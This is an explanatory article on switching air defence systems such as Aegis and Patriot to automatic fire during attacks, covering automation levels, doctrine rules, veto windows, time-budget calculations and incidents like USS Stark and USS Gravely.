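# Handing full control to automation in the middle of a crisis

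## What does it mean to hand over control in the middle of a crisis?

Some weapons, aircraft and trading systems have a mode in which the machine acts by itself unless a person stops it. Handing over control in a crisis means switching on such a mode after the danger has appeared, usually because events are moving faster than the people in charge can decide. Air defence is the clearest example, since a crew may have only minutes or seconds between first radar contact and impact. Pilots, drivers and stock exchange operators face related choices.

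Suppose a warship is escorting tankers through a strait when its radar picks up six fast objects, all closing. So far that day, the captain has required human approval for every shot. The ship's combat system proposes a target, and it fires only if an officer presses a key. The captain estimates that the crew can work through three of the six before the first one hits. One of the six is flying higher than the others and has not answered IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. It may be hostile, or it may be a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. The captain can keep requiring approval and expect some of the missiles to get through, or turn on a setting under which the ship fires at everything that meets its criteria, and hope that somebody spots a mistake in time to stop it.

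### The steps between detection and impact

The captain faces a sequence of steps. The radar detects an object, and the system records it as a track with a position, a speed, a course and an assigned identity that may be wrong. Next come a judgement about what the track is, a decision whether to attack it, and the shot. Even after the shot there may be time to stop. For example, the crew of a Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can abort a missile in flight. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, uses the military name for the whole chain, the "detect-to-engage" sequence. The engagement itself runs from the decision to fire until the end of the weapon's flight.

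Engineers can automate any of these steps and leave the others to people, and they have done so in different combinations for eighty years. Fido, an American torpedo of 1943, used underwater microphones to find a submarine and home in on it, but only after an aircrew had dropped it in the right place. SAGE, the computer network that directed American air defence from the late 1950s, automated earlier steps. It combined data from many radars to track aircraft and showed its operators which defences were within range, and the operators then ordered the attack.

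Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, call it meaningless to describe a machine as "autonomous" without naming the task. A toaster and a mine both run without supervision once someone has set them, but they differ in their task and in the harm done if it goes wrong.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work a machine can take over into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can set the level of automation for each kind on a separate scale, so a system may do nearly all of the analysis but choose none of the actions.

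The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from Sheridan's earlier work. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reprints a version of it for air defence commanders. At level 1 the operator does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests one action and executes it if the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the action before the computer executes it, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the operator. The captain's choice in the strait is roughly a step from level 5 to level 6.

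Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens if nobody does anything, so it is a bigger step than it sounds. Scharre and Horowitz criticize scales of this kind, pointing out that different authors' levels rarely match and that a Pentagon advisory board gave up on levels altogether in 2012. But the difference between levels 5 and 6 does not depend on how they are numbered.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

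Under manual control, people do the whole job. The anti-aircraft gunners whom Hawley and colleagues describe found their targets by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. In semi-automatic mode, the machine identifies and ranks targets but fires only when a person orders it to. In automatic mode, the machine fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it.

A second set of terms describes the same arrangements by the person's role. A person is in the loop when the machine must wait for a human action before it continues, on the loop when the machine can do the task alone but the person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop when nobody can intervene.

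| Mode | Who picks the target | If the person does nothing | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person | No shot | In the loop |
| Semi-automatic | The machine proposes, a person orders | No shot | In the loop |
| Automatic, with a way to stop it | The machine | The machine fires | On the loop |
| Automatic, with no way to stop it | The machine | The machine fires | Out of the loop |

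The term "in the loop" is useful but ambiguous. In an example from *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, a pilot identifies a hostile track and launches a radar-guided air-to-air missile, which flies to the area, finds the track with its own radar and steers to it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it covers only the final guidance. The label isn't a fixed property of the hardware either. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on how the US military uses the term, DiNapoli (2026) cites a description of one system that can run with a person in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers.

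In a crisis handover, the loop that matters is the one around the decision to attack a particular track. Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when a person activates them. A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects targets after a person activates it. So a captain who turns on automatic fire is making one decision that covers many shots, some of them at objects the radar has not yet detected.

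When a person hands full control to a computer in the middle of a crisis, they are doing what Sheridan calls trading control. The hard question is when to hand over and when to take back. Sheridan distinguishes this from sharing control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of a job at the same time, and the difficulty is deciding which tasks should go to which. Hawley and colleagues apply the idea to air defence, where a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode for a ballistic missile is trading control to the computer.

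### Building the mode, authorising it, switching it on

Handing control to such a system takes at least three decisions, made by different people at different times. Engineers and the officials who fund them decide to build an automatic mode. Commanders and governments decide in advance who may use it and under what conditions. Then somebody at a console, under attack, decides to switch it on. Public argument often treats these decisions as a single act of "letting the machine decide".

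The history of Patriot shows that an army can field an automatic mode years before it authorises crews to use it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, asked one of the contractor's engineers where the logic of the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, an earlier missile defence system meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. The designers included the mode because the logic was available and because some Cold War emergencies might call for it. But when the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did not switch it on until the 1991 Gulf War, when they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

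Current American policy also keeps the decisions separate, at least on paper. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The people who authorise a weapon's use, direct it or operate it have separate duties of care. The system on the captain's ship would probably not need the senior review, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, meaning attacks with more simultaneous threats than the defenders can handle one by one.

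Predelegation means giving a person or a machine authority in advance to act under stated conditions. It is older than automatic fire, and lack of time was the reason for it from the start. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian advised President Eisenhower on surprise attack. According to the National Security Archive (2010), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the panel argued that in the hectic interval after Soviet bombers were detected, there would be little or no chance to get the president's permission to use nuclear air defence weapons. In April 1956 Eisenhower gave that permission in advance for certain emergencies. When a magazine later asked General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, whether he would have to wire Washington first, he said no, though his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing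 went off."

Other documents from the National Security Archive show that top commanders were also authorised to respond with nuclear weapons after an attack if nobody could reach the president. The wording of the conditions was strict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, much of it still secret, limits the authority to cases in which "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly rules out an alternative that censors have blacked out. It also allows the commander to assume an attack on the United States only after establishing, by set procedures, that communications are impossible. Christopher Bright, the historian whose book the Archive was presenting, nevertheless thinks that the air defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because there were so many of them and because the advance authority could have led to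 inadvertent use in a crisis.

An automatic mode is predelegation to a machine. General Partridge's officers still had to judge whether the stated condition held, that is, whether the aircraft on their screens was hostile. In automatic mode, the machine applies the condition as its programmers and crew have written it, even to cases that none of them had in mind. Hawley calls this logic "brittle", the engineers' word for logic that cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, such as the odd track in the strait.

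A captain who switches the mode on therefore always depends on how others built it and on the terms under which others authorised it. The captain has no right to use it without that authorisation, and cannot correct the design or the orders in the minute that remains. If the engineers set the identification criteria too loosely, or if the standing orders assume empty skies when the strait lies under an airline route, the automation will act quickly on those errors. The captain still has to decide whether this is the kind of emergency for which the mode and the orders exist.

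### The right to stop the machine

"Full control" is a slightly misleading phrase, because people usually stay at the console. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes by 2015. The Department of Defense defines such a system as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The captain gives up the requirement that a person approve each shot, but keeps the right to stop the machine. Much of the dispute over automatic modes is about how much this right is worth.

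A veto may not be an effective safeguard, because crews switch to automatic when they lack the time to decide, and they would have to decide to stop the machine under the same time pressure. The veto window, the time between the first sign that the machine will act and the last moment at which a person can prevent the harm, may be shorter than the time a person needs to notice that something is wrong. But a veto requires less of people than approval does. The captain's crew could not authorise six shots in time, but they might be able to let five go ahead and focus entirely on the sixth. Evidence is needed to tell whether they would pick out the right one.

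Bode and Watts (2021) take a pessimistic view of human control in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and closely examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more tasks, they argue, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up in "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They say that, besides being able to abort, an operator with meaningful control must understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the machine's output. Because the four cases they examined closely are all failures, the study cannot show how often supervisors have prevented one. Hawley, who knows one system from the inside, reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew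 is in effect fully automated.

Work, by contrast, argues that once a responsible person deliberately starts a lawful attack, the machine may finish the sequence without further human oversight. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small guided weapons over a group of vehicles, seconds before they strike. Supervising each weapon would take 40 operators. The argument is convincing for that bomb because a person has already chosen the group of vehicles, but it is less convincing for the captain because nobody has chosen the targets that the ship will fire at after the switch to automation. If Work is right even so, the captain has to exercise nearly all the human judgement when deciding to activate the system, with perhaps a minute to decide. If Bode and Watts are right, that decision is not enough, and the people who stay at the console need time, knowledge and training that they may not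 have in a crisis.

Which of them is right depends on how crews switch such modes on, how much time they have, and whether crews that keep the firing decision make fewer mistakes. It also depends on why automation so often surprises the people who remain in charge, and whether they can take back control once the machine is acting. We need to answer these questions before we can say when a shortage of time justifies the handover, and what the law and military rules should require of the person who makes it.

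## How does an air defence crew switch to automatic fire?

A US Navy captain switches to automatic fire by activating rules that the crew wrote and tested before the fight. A Patriot crew changes the system's operating mode, which follows rules written by engineers. The naval crew can therefore choose fairly precisely which decisions to hand over, while the Patriot crew hands over most of them at once.

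### From radar echo to firing rule

The captain's ship in the strait would probably carry Aegis, a combat system the Navy fielded in 1983 and has since put on more than 80 warships. Its main radar can simultaneously search the sky, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles. Leading Edge's *Combat Systems Engineering & Integration* (2013), an issue of a Navy engineering magazine, shows the process as a closed loop from search and detection through tracking and guidance to the intercept.

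When the radar picks up an object, Aegis opens a track and starts to classify it. A computer called Command and Decision compares the track with the doctrine statements that are active at that moment. A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that tells the system how to treat tracks with given characteristics. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper by a Navy commander at the Naval War College, lists those characteristics from an engineering article of 1987:

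- geometry, meaning range, bearing and height
- motion, meaning course, speed, whether the object is approaching and how close it will pass
- identity, such as friendly, unknown or hostile
- the reply to IFF
- category, meaning air, surface or underwater

An invented example shows how such a rule works. The numbers are made up:

*If a track is in the air, within 20 nautical miles, below 1,000 feet, approaching faster than 450 knots and due to pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship, and if it has no friendly identity and gives no IFF reply, then fire at it.*

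| Condition | Cruise missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | Met | Met |
| Within 20 nautical miles | Met (15) | Met (15) |
| Below 1,000 feet | Met (50 feet) | Not met (12,000 feet) |
| Approaching faster than 450 knots | Met (550 knots) | Not met (350 knots) |
| Due to pass within 2 nautical miles | Met | Met |
| No friendly identity | Met (unknown) | Met (unknown) |
| No IFF reply | Met | Not met (civilian reply) |
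| Result | The ship fires | The ship holds fire |

The airliner fails three of the rule's conditions, so a broken transponder alone would not make it a target. The rule also excludes the odd track in the strait because it is flying higher than the others. Excluding it is correct if it is a friendly aircraft, but could be fatal if it is a missile that will dive on the ship.

Drones make such rules harder to write, because many of them fly like aircraft. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes officers on the fight against the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who began firing on ships in the Red Sea in 2023. A former destroyer commander said he would first assume that an unknown track heading for the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots was an American F/A-18 fighter. But an attacking drone may appear at the same bearing and range,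 perhaps at a lower altitude, and sailors or radar systems sometimes swap the two tracks. Suppose the crew changes the invented rule to catch drones, lowering the minimum speed to 300 knots and raising the maximum altitude to 5,000 feet. A fighter descending towards its carrier could then meet every condition except the two about identity and IFF.

Those two conditions depend on working equipment. In December 2025 the Navy released its investigation of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea a year earlier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the cruise, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down. The captain ordered that shot, but automatic fire under a doctrine statement would have relied on the same faulty IFF. The Navy found the IFF software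 problem on other types of ship too, and said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis.

A firing rule may also rely on an identity that another rule assigned. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three kinds of doctrine that apply before any firing decision. IFF doctrine automatically challenges tracks within a chosen area. Identification doctrine labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, course and IFF reply. Drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the display if they look like false echoes, for example from weather. A crew can activate each of these separately, so it may keep the firing decision while a computer labels tracks or removes them from the display. The former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that sailors can get so used to dropping clutter that they drop a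 missile's track too.

### Four settings

Aegis has four settings for engagement. On Manual, sailors carry out each step against each track. On Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, the calculation that makes the missile meet its target, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before anything launches. Only Auto-Special lets the ship fire without a further human order at tracks that meet the loaded rules.

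A captain can use different settings for different types of target. One doctrine statement can apply Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may give little warning, while another applies Auto SM to aircraft. If the crew in the strait has already written rules that separate the six tracks, the captain could let the ship fire by itself at the five low ones and leave the sixth for a human to decide.

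### Writing and testing the rules

Months before a deployment, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis meet as a review board. They consider the ship's likely missions and the intelligence on the region, then draft doctrine statements for the captain to approve. Captain Pete Galluch, then commander of the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, explained this process to Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* and described his visit in 2018. Montgomery adds that a crew should update the statements when the ship moves to another region, since the threats differ.

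The crew also groups the statements into packages. Non-saturation packages are for times when people can examine each track carefully, and saturation packages are for saturation attacks. Because the statements in a package may overlap, the crew tests beforehand how they work together. The captain can then activate a whole package in seconds with one button.

When the ship reaches the area, the crew runs the rules again with the weapons disabled, to see whether any local traffic would cause the ship to fire. This check is sensible but limited, because it covers only the objects within radar range at the time. A rule that correctly excludes airliners for a week may still match a damaged aircraft flying low with its transponder off.

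Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless he or she has given that authority in written orders to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information centre. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as he had it tested and ready. He thought manual control works well against one or two missiles, but stops working when a watch of ten or twelve people is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats while cruise missiles arrive from several directions. He wanted automatic fire mainly because a crew that busy can miss a missile altogether.

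Some of this has probably changed since 2018. *SAS2021 AEGIS and Forge* (2021), a presentation by NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, lists a mission planner meant to optimise the combat system's "resources and doctrine", which suggests that software now helps crews to arrange their rules. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that the Navy and Lockheed Martin also developed new software for destroyers in the Red Sea and fielded it during the fighting. By January 2025, naval forces there had used a feedback system 55 times in 15 months to make quick changes to tactics and software (Defense Daily, 2025). These changes can correct problems sooner, but a crew that tested its package before an update has reason to test it again.

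### The Fire Inhibit Switch

An active rule cannot launch a missile by itself, because the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch controls the electrical power needed for launch. If the key is missing or set to red, no voltage reaches the missiles, whatever command the computer sends. When the tactical action officer turns the key to green, the weapons are live. The crew also uses this switch to test its rules safely.

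The ship therefore fires automatically as soon as an Auto-Special rule is active, the key is green and a track meets the rule. If a matching track is already on the screen, turning the key amounts to an order to fire. If the key is already green, the ship fires when a matching track appears, and the crew can only try to stop the shot.

At Dahlgren, Scharre watched sailors fire at simulated tracks from the same kind of consoles they would use at sea, with Galluch playing the captain.

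| Setting | What the crew did | Time to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Prepared the shot step by step, turned the key to green and fired on Galluch's order | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Fired after the computer had prepared part of the shot | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Turned the key to green and fired | Not reported |
| Auto-Special | Turned the key to green and did nothing more | A handful of heartbeats |

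After the Auto-Special launch, the tactical action officer turned the key straight back to red. Galluch then had the crew repeat the Auto-Special shot and ordered them to abort it. A sailor pressed a button, and the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight within seconds.

The demonstration shows that a crew can keep some control over automatic fire before and after launch. But each test involved a single track that the sailors were expecting. In the Auto-Special test, the track was on the screen before Galluch ordered the key turned to green, so a person still chose when to fire and could look at the target first. In a saturation attack, the crew would presumably have to leave the key on green while new tracks appeared. Scharre's account doesn't include a test of that situation, in which the crew would have to spot one wrong target among many right ones.

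Public accounts do not make clear how often Navy crews use Auto-Special at sea. Montgomery writes that the Navy does not operate Aegis without a human in the process, and that the doctrine statements and the key together put a deliberate break before the engagement. Aegis operators told Montgomery they kept a human involved because they regarded the decision to kill as the commanding officer's responsibility and did not trust the system enough to let it fire alone. They distrusted it partly because the radar can show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do, especially near a coast, and partly because they did not fully understand how their doctrine statements interacted. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the operators are too suspicious.

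Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze near a Chinese-held reef. The key is off, the rules require human permission, and the crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact of supersonic missiles. A fictional attack is weak evidence about real ones, but it does show the risk of sailing with weapons locked, because somebody has to notice the attack and unlock them before any automatic rule can help.

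### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot crew works from an engagement control station, a cabin linked to the battery's radar and launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several such stations, and an Air Force authority above it grants permission to fire. Kahn and colleagues describe separate controls for identification and engagement. The crew can identify tracks itself or let the system do so, then set engagement to semi-automatic or automatic mode.

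Patriot inherited its automatic logic from Safeguard, an earlier missile defence system, and Hawley explained in 2017 why that logic had suited Safeguard better. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer controlled most of the battle at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft. A government fighting a nuclear war would also accept a very high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where airliners, friendly jets, drones and enemy missiles share the sky, so it has many more chances to mistake one for another.

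Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. It has few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators can influence the system's logic while it is running. A Patriot crew can adjust much less than an Aegis captain, who can write a rule that leaves a worrying kind of track to a person.

Patriot has an automatic mode specifically for tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range kind that armies fire at bases and cities. Hawley accepts that these engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to handle step by step. A crew can automate the defence against these missiles without automating the defence against aircraft. But if the computer mistakes an aircraft or a false echo for a ballistic missile, the automatic mode applies to that track too.

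After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders improvised a way to hold back automatic fire. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Like the Navy's key, this let people check a target before the system fired. But it also meant that "bring your launchers to ready", which sounds like an order to prepare, became an order to fire if a target was waiting. Misunderstanding of that order contributed to a second shootdown. Unlike Galluch's sailors, who had practised with a switch whose purpose they all knew, the Patriot crews were using a workaround in the middle of a war.

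### Trusting the crew or trusting the system

| | Aegis, in accounts from 2018 to 2024 | Patriot, in accounts from 2017 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The ship's crew, with the captain's approval | Engineers, years before the fight |
| Who may activate automatic fire | The captain, or the tactical action officer with written authority | The operators, under Army guidance that in 2002 made automatic mode the default |
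| How finely people can set it | Rule by rule, using height, speed, course, identity, IFF and type of threat | Mostly on or off, with a separate automatic mode for ballistic missiles |
| How people stop it | Halt the engagement, turn the key to red or abort the missile in flight | Halt the engagement, put the launchers on standby or abort the missile in flight |

The two systems have much the same capabilities, so Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference in use to the services that operate them. The Army came to favour automation, reversing its original guidance after the automatic mode's apparent success in the Gulf War. By 2002 it was telling crews to fight in automatic mode by default. Training consisted largely of drills, and operators learned to react fast and trust the system. The Navy favoured human judgement, and several qualified sailors help to identify each air track. They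 can do so by hand even while the system is in an automatic mode.

According to Scharre, an Aegis doctrine statement records what the ship's captain wants to happen, whereas Patriot's logic records what its designers thought should happen, and the operators may not know why. This is a good argument for letting crews write their own rules, but doing so gives them more control only if they can predict the rules' combined effect, which depends on testing. The operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand how their rules worked together, so a ship might still do something its captain never intended.

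A human decision does not always involve more thought than a programmed one. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that the IFF equipment may be faulty and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to check the contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual continues, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This is also an if-then rule, and it is cruder than the invented doctrine statement above, which also checks height and speed. Human decisions have led to fatal mistakes in both services. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 on its captain's order, and in some of the Patriot incidents of 2003 the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the wrong target.

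Hawley reports that between 2003 and 2017 the Army added oversight to the firing decision and began teaching operators to question the system's identifications. The Air Force also kept the authority to approve any Patriot shot, although he notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval. Hawley does not want the automatic mode removed. He argues that trusting the machine too little is also an error, because operators who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. His account may be out of date. In August 2026 Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* described Army crews as being in the largest air and missile defence fight in American history, and that experience could have changed how they use the modes.

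### Guns and drone defences

Warships also carry a simpler automatic defence for missiles that get past the others. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and can operate fully autonomously, according to an undated guide from the military news site Task & Purpose. It covers only a small area around the ship, which limits what it can hit by mistake. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*).

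Newer equipment often automates aiming, but a person can still decide whether to fire. *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* (Sampson, 2026) describes software that helps vehicle-mounted weapons hit drones while both are moving. In November 2026 the British company BAE Systems demonstrated a boat that could steer itself, pick out a simulated threat and pursue it. According to *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026), the boat's system took control of the gun only after a person had identified the target and authorised the engagement. BAE says the system then scored direct hits from about a kilometre away, while a former Royal Marine operating the gun by hand had to close to about 500 metres for comparable results. If the company's figures are right, a crew can benefit considerably from automated aiming and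 still decide on every shot, at least when it faces one target at a time.

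## How much time does a crew have, and when is it too little?

The time a crew has to decide on a shot depends mainly on how far away its radar first sees the attacker and how fast the attacker flies. Ships get especially little warning of sea-skimming cruise missiles, because the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. A short calculation for that case shows roughly when a person no longer has time to approve each shot.

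### The time budget for one missile

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot see an object below its horizon. From a height *h*, the horizon lies at a distance of √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the radius of the Earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With the distance in kilometres and the height in metres, this gives 4.12√*h*. A missile above the water comes into view a little before it reaches that horizon, so its height adds a second term:

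*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

Here *h*₁ is the height of the radar and *h*₂ is the height of the missile. With a radar at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, the square roots are 4 and 2, and the radar can first detect the missile about 25 km away. These heights and the speeds and times below are illustrative.

The crew can't use all the time that remains, because its own interceptor has to fly out to meet the missile. Suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. If *r* is the distance at which the hit must happen, *v* the missile's speed and *u* the interceptor's speed, the time left before launch is:

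*T* = (*d* − *r*)/*v* − *r*/*u*

| | Subsonic missile, 290 m/s | Supersonic missile, 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 85 seconds | 25 seconds |
| From the horizon to the 5 km point | 68 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Left before launch | 63 seconds | 15 seconds |

The last row has to cover every step from the first track to the launch, not just the decision. Phillips noted in *Battle Group Operations* (1981) that a group of warships must also choose which ship fires, send it the order, point a guidance radar, calculate the interceptor's path, and fire again if the first shot misses. For a missile flying at three times the speed of sound and detected 100 nautical miles away, Phillips found that the whole sequence had to fit into less than three minutes. The group might have to run several dozen such sequences at once.

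In the illustrative case, a crew facing the subsonic missile has time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses. If the crew needs five seconds to see the miss and the second interceptor flies for another five, the first must meet the missile about 8 km out. That still leaves the crew about 50 seconds before it must launch the first interceptor. This plan fails against the supersonic missile because the first interceptor would have to launch while the missile was 30 km away and still below the horizon. The crew would have to fire two interceptors together or rely on one.

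Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement have outdated assumptions about how much time is available, and the supersonic column supports that concern. But the missiles' speed may be only part of the reason the crew has so little time in Montgomery's fictional attack on USS Nitze. If those missiles had flown in at 4 metres, a radar like the one above could have detected them about 20 seconds before the alarm sounded, so late detection or a late alarm would also have reduced the crew's time.

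### Several missiles at once

If one crew handles targets one at a time and needs *s* seconds for each, then *n* targets that appear together take *n* × *s* seconds. The crew can approve every shot only if that total is no more than *T*.

A crew that needs 20 seconds per target can deal with three subsonic missiles in 60 of the 63 available seconds. Four would take 80 seconds, so the fourth shot would come too late. The 20-second figure seems plausible, given that sailors at the Navy's Aegis training centre launched by hand in well under a minute. The captain in the strait, whose crew could deal with three of six missiles, is in about this position.

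The same crew fails against a single supersonic missile, because the crew needs 20 seconds and has 15. Against four subsonic missiles, it has enough time for each target but not for all four. A second team working in parallel could take two of the subsonic missiles, and both teams would finish in 40 seconds. But a second team is little help against a single supersonic missile, because one decision can't be split between two teams. The crew has to see that missile sooner or need less than 20 seconds, for instance because a computer has already prepared the shot.

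The spacing of the missiles matters as well as their number. If the subsonic missiles cross the horizon 10 seconds apart, each has a later deadline than the one before it. The crew then approves the fourth shot with 13 seconds to spare and doesn't fall behind until the sixth. If the missiles come at least 20 seconds apart, the crew never falls behind, though it may tire or run out of interceptors. The destroyer USS Carney once faced twelve drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, according to Task & Purpose, an average of one every 43 minutes.

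### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The Stark fired no weapons. Three days later its captain, Glenn Brindel, said the ship's defences had been working but there had been no time to use them. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said the first warning of a missile came when a lookout saw it, a few seconds before it struck.

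Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with parts blacked out. According to his chronology, the crew had much longer than a few seconds.

| Local time (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain learns that an Iraqi aircraft is flying south and tells the tactical action officer to watch it closely |
| 20:50 | The sailor who operates the Phalanx gun leaves for the toilet |
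| 21:01 | A sailor begins to track the aircraft continuously on radar |
| 21:03 | With the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, the sailor asks to send a radio warning, and an officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile. The tactical action officer notices the turn and has someone call the captain, who does not answer |
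| 21:08 | The aircraft fires its second missile while the ship is radioing warnings |
| 21:09 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach the tactical action officer. Both missiles hit |

The crew had about four minutes after the aircraft turned and about two after the first launch, both more than the 63 seconds in the illustrative budget. A radar plane's crew had also told the ship's crew about the aircraft more than an hour earlier, describing it as "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The captain may be right that he personally had only seconds, but his crew had minutes. The watch lost that time because it expected the aircraft to fly past, as others had, and because nobody was at the weapons control officer's console when the attack began.

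The ship's Phalanx gun had an automatic mode that could fire without waiting for an order, but someone had to turn the gun on first. Sharp found that it was on standby throughout the attack, while according to the U.S. Naval Institute the crew put it on standby only at about 21:08. In either case it was not ready to fire, and it also had an intermittent wiring fault. Officers who did not expect an attack saw no reason to turn the gun on until it was too late.

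### USS Gravely, 2024

The destroyer USS Gravely came much closer to the limit when it used its Phalanx on a Houthi missile about a mile away. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported that the ship faced a single anti-ship cruise missile, fired at about 11:30 pm on 30 January, and suffered no damage or injuries. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles of this kind at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

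Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres per second. At that speed, the missile was about five seconds from the ship at one mile, and would have been about 42 seconds away at eight miles. With the heights assumed above, radar could have detected it 80 seconds before impact.

The crew faced only one missile, so it was not overwhelmed by targets. It probably had enough time too, since other destroyers had dealt with such missiles much further out. Perhaps the ship detected the missile late, an interceptor missed, or somebody hesitated. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* said it was unclear how the missile got through. A defence official who spoke to Military Times (2024) would not explain why the longer-range weapons had not stopped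 it, but denied that the Houthis' attacks had become more sophisticated.

It is still unclear whether the gun fired by itself or on a sailor's order. With five seconds left, a sailor had time to press a button but hardly enough to begin identifying the object.

### Ballistic missiles at sea

The Houthis also fired ballistic missiles at ships, which nobody had done before. These fly high, so the horizon hides them for less of their flight, but they travel at about five times the speed of sound. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gives that figure in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, a transcript of a CBS programme from early 2024, and says a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him from the same interview as putting the whole flight at about 75 seconds. The captain therefore has between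 an eighth and a fifth of the flight to decide. Detection, tracking and the interceptor's own flight presumably take up most of the rest.

Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told CBS that he could see these missiles when they were one to two minutes away, and agreed with the figure of 9 to 15 seconds. By then his ship and three others had shot down more than a dozen. This is the best public evidence that 15 seconds can be enough for a captain to decide, at least when the crew is expecting an attack and few missiles arrive together. If two arrived at once and the captain dealt with them in turn, he would have half as long to decide on each.

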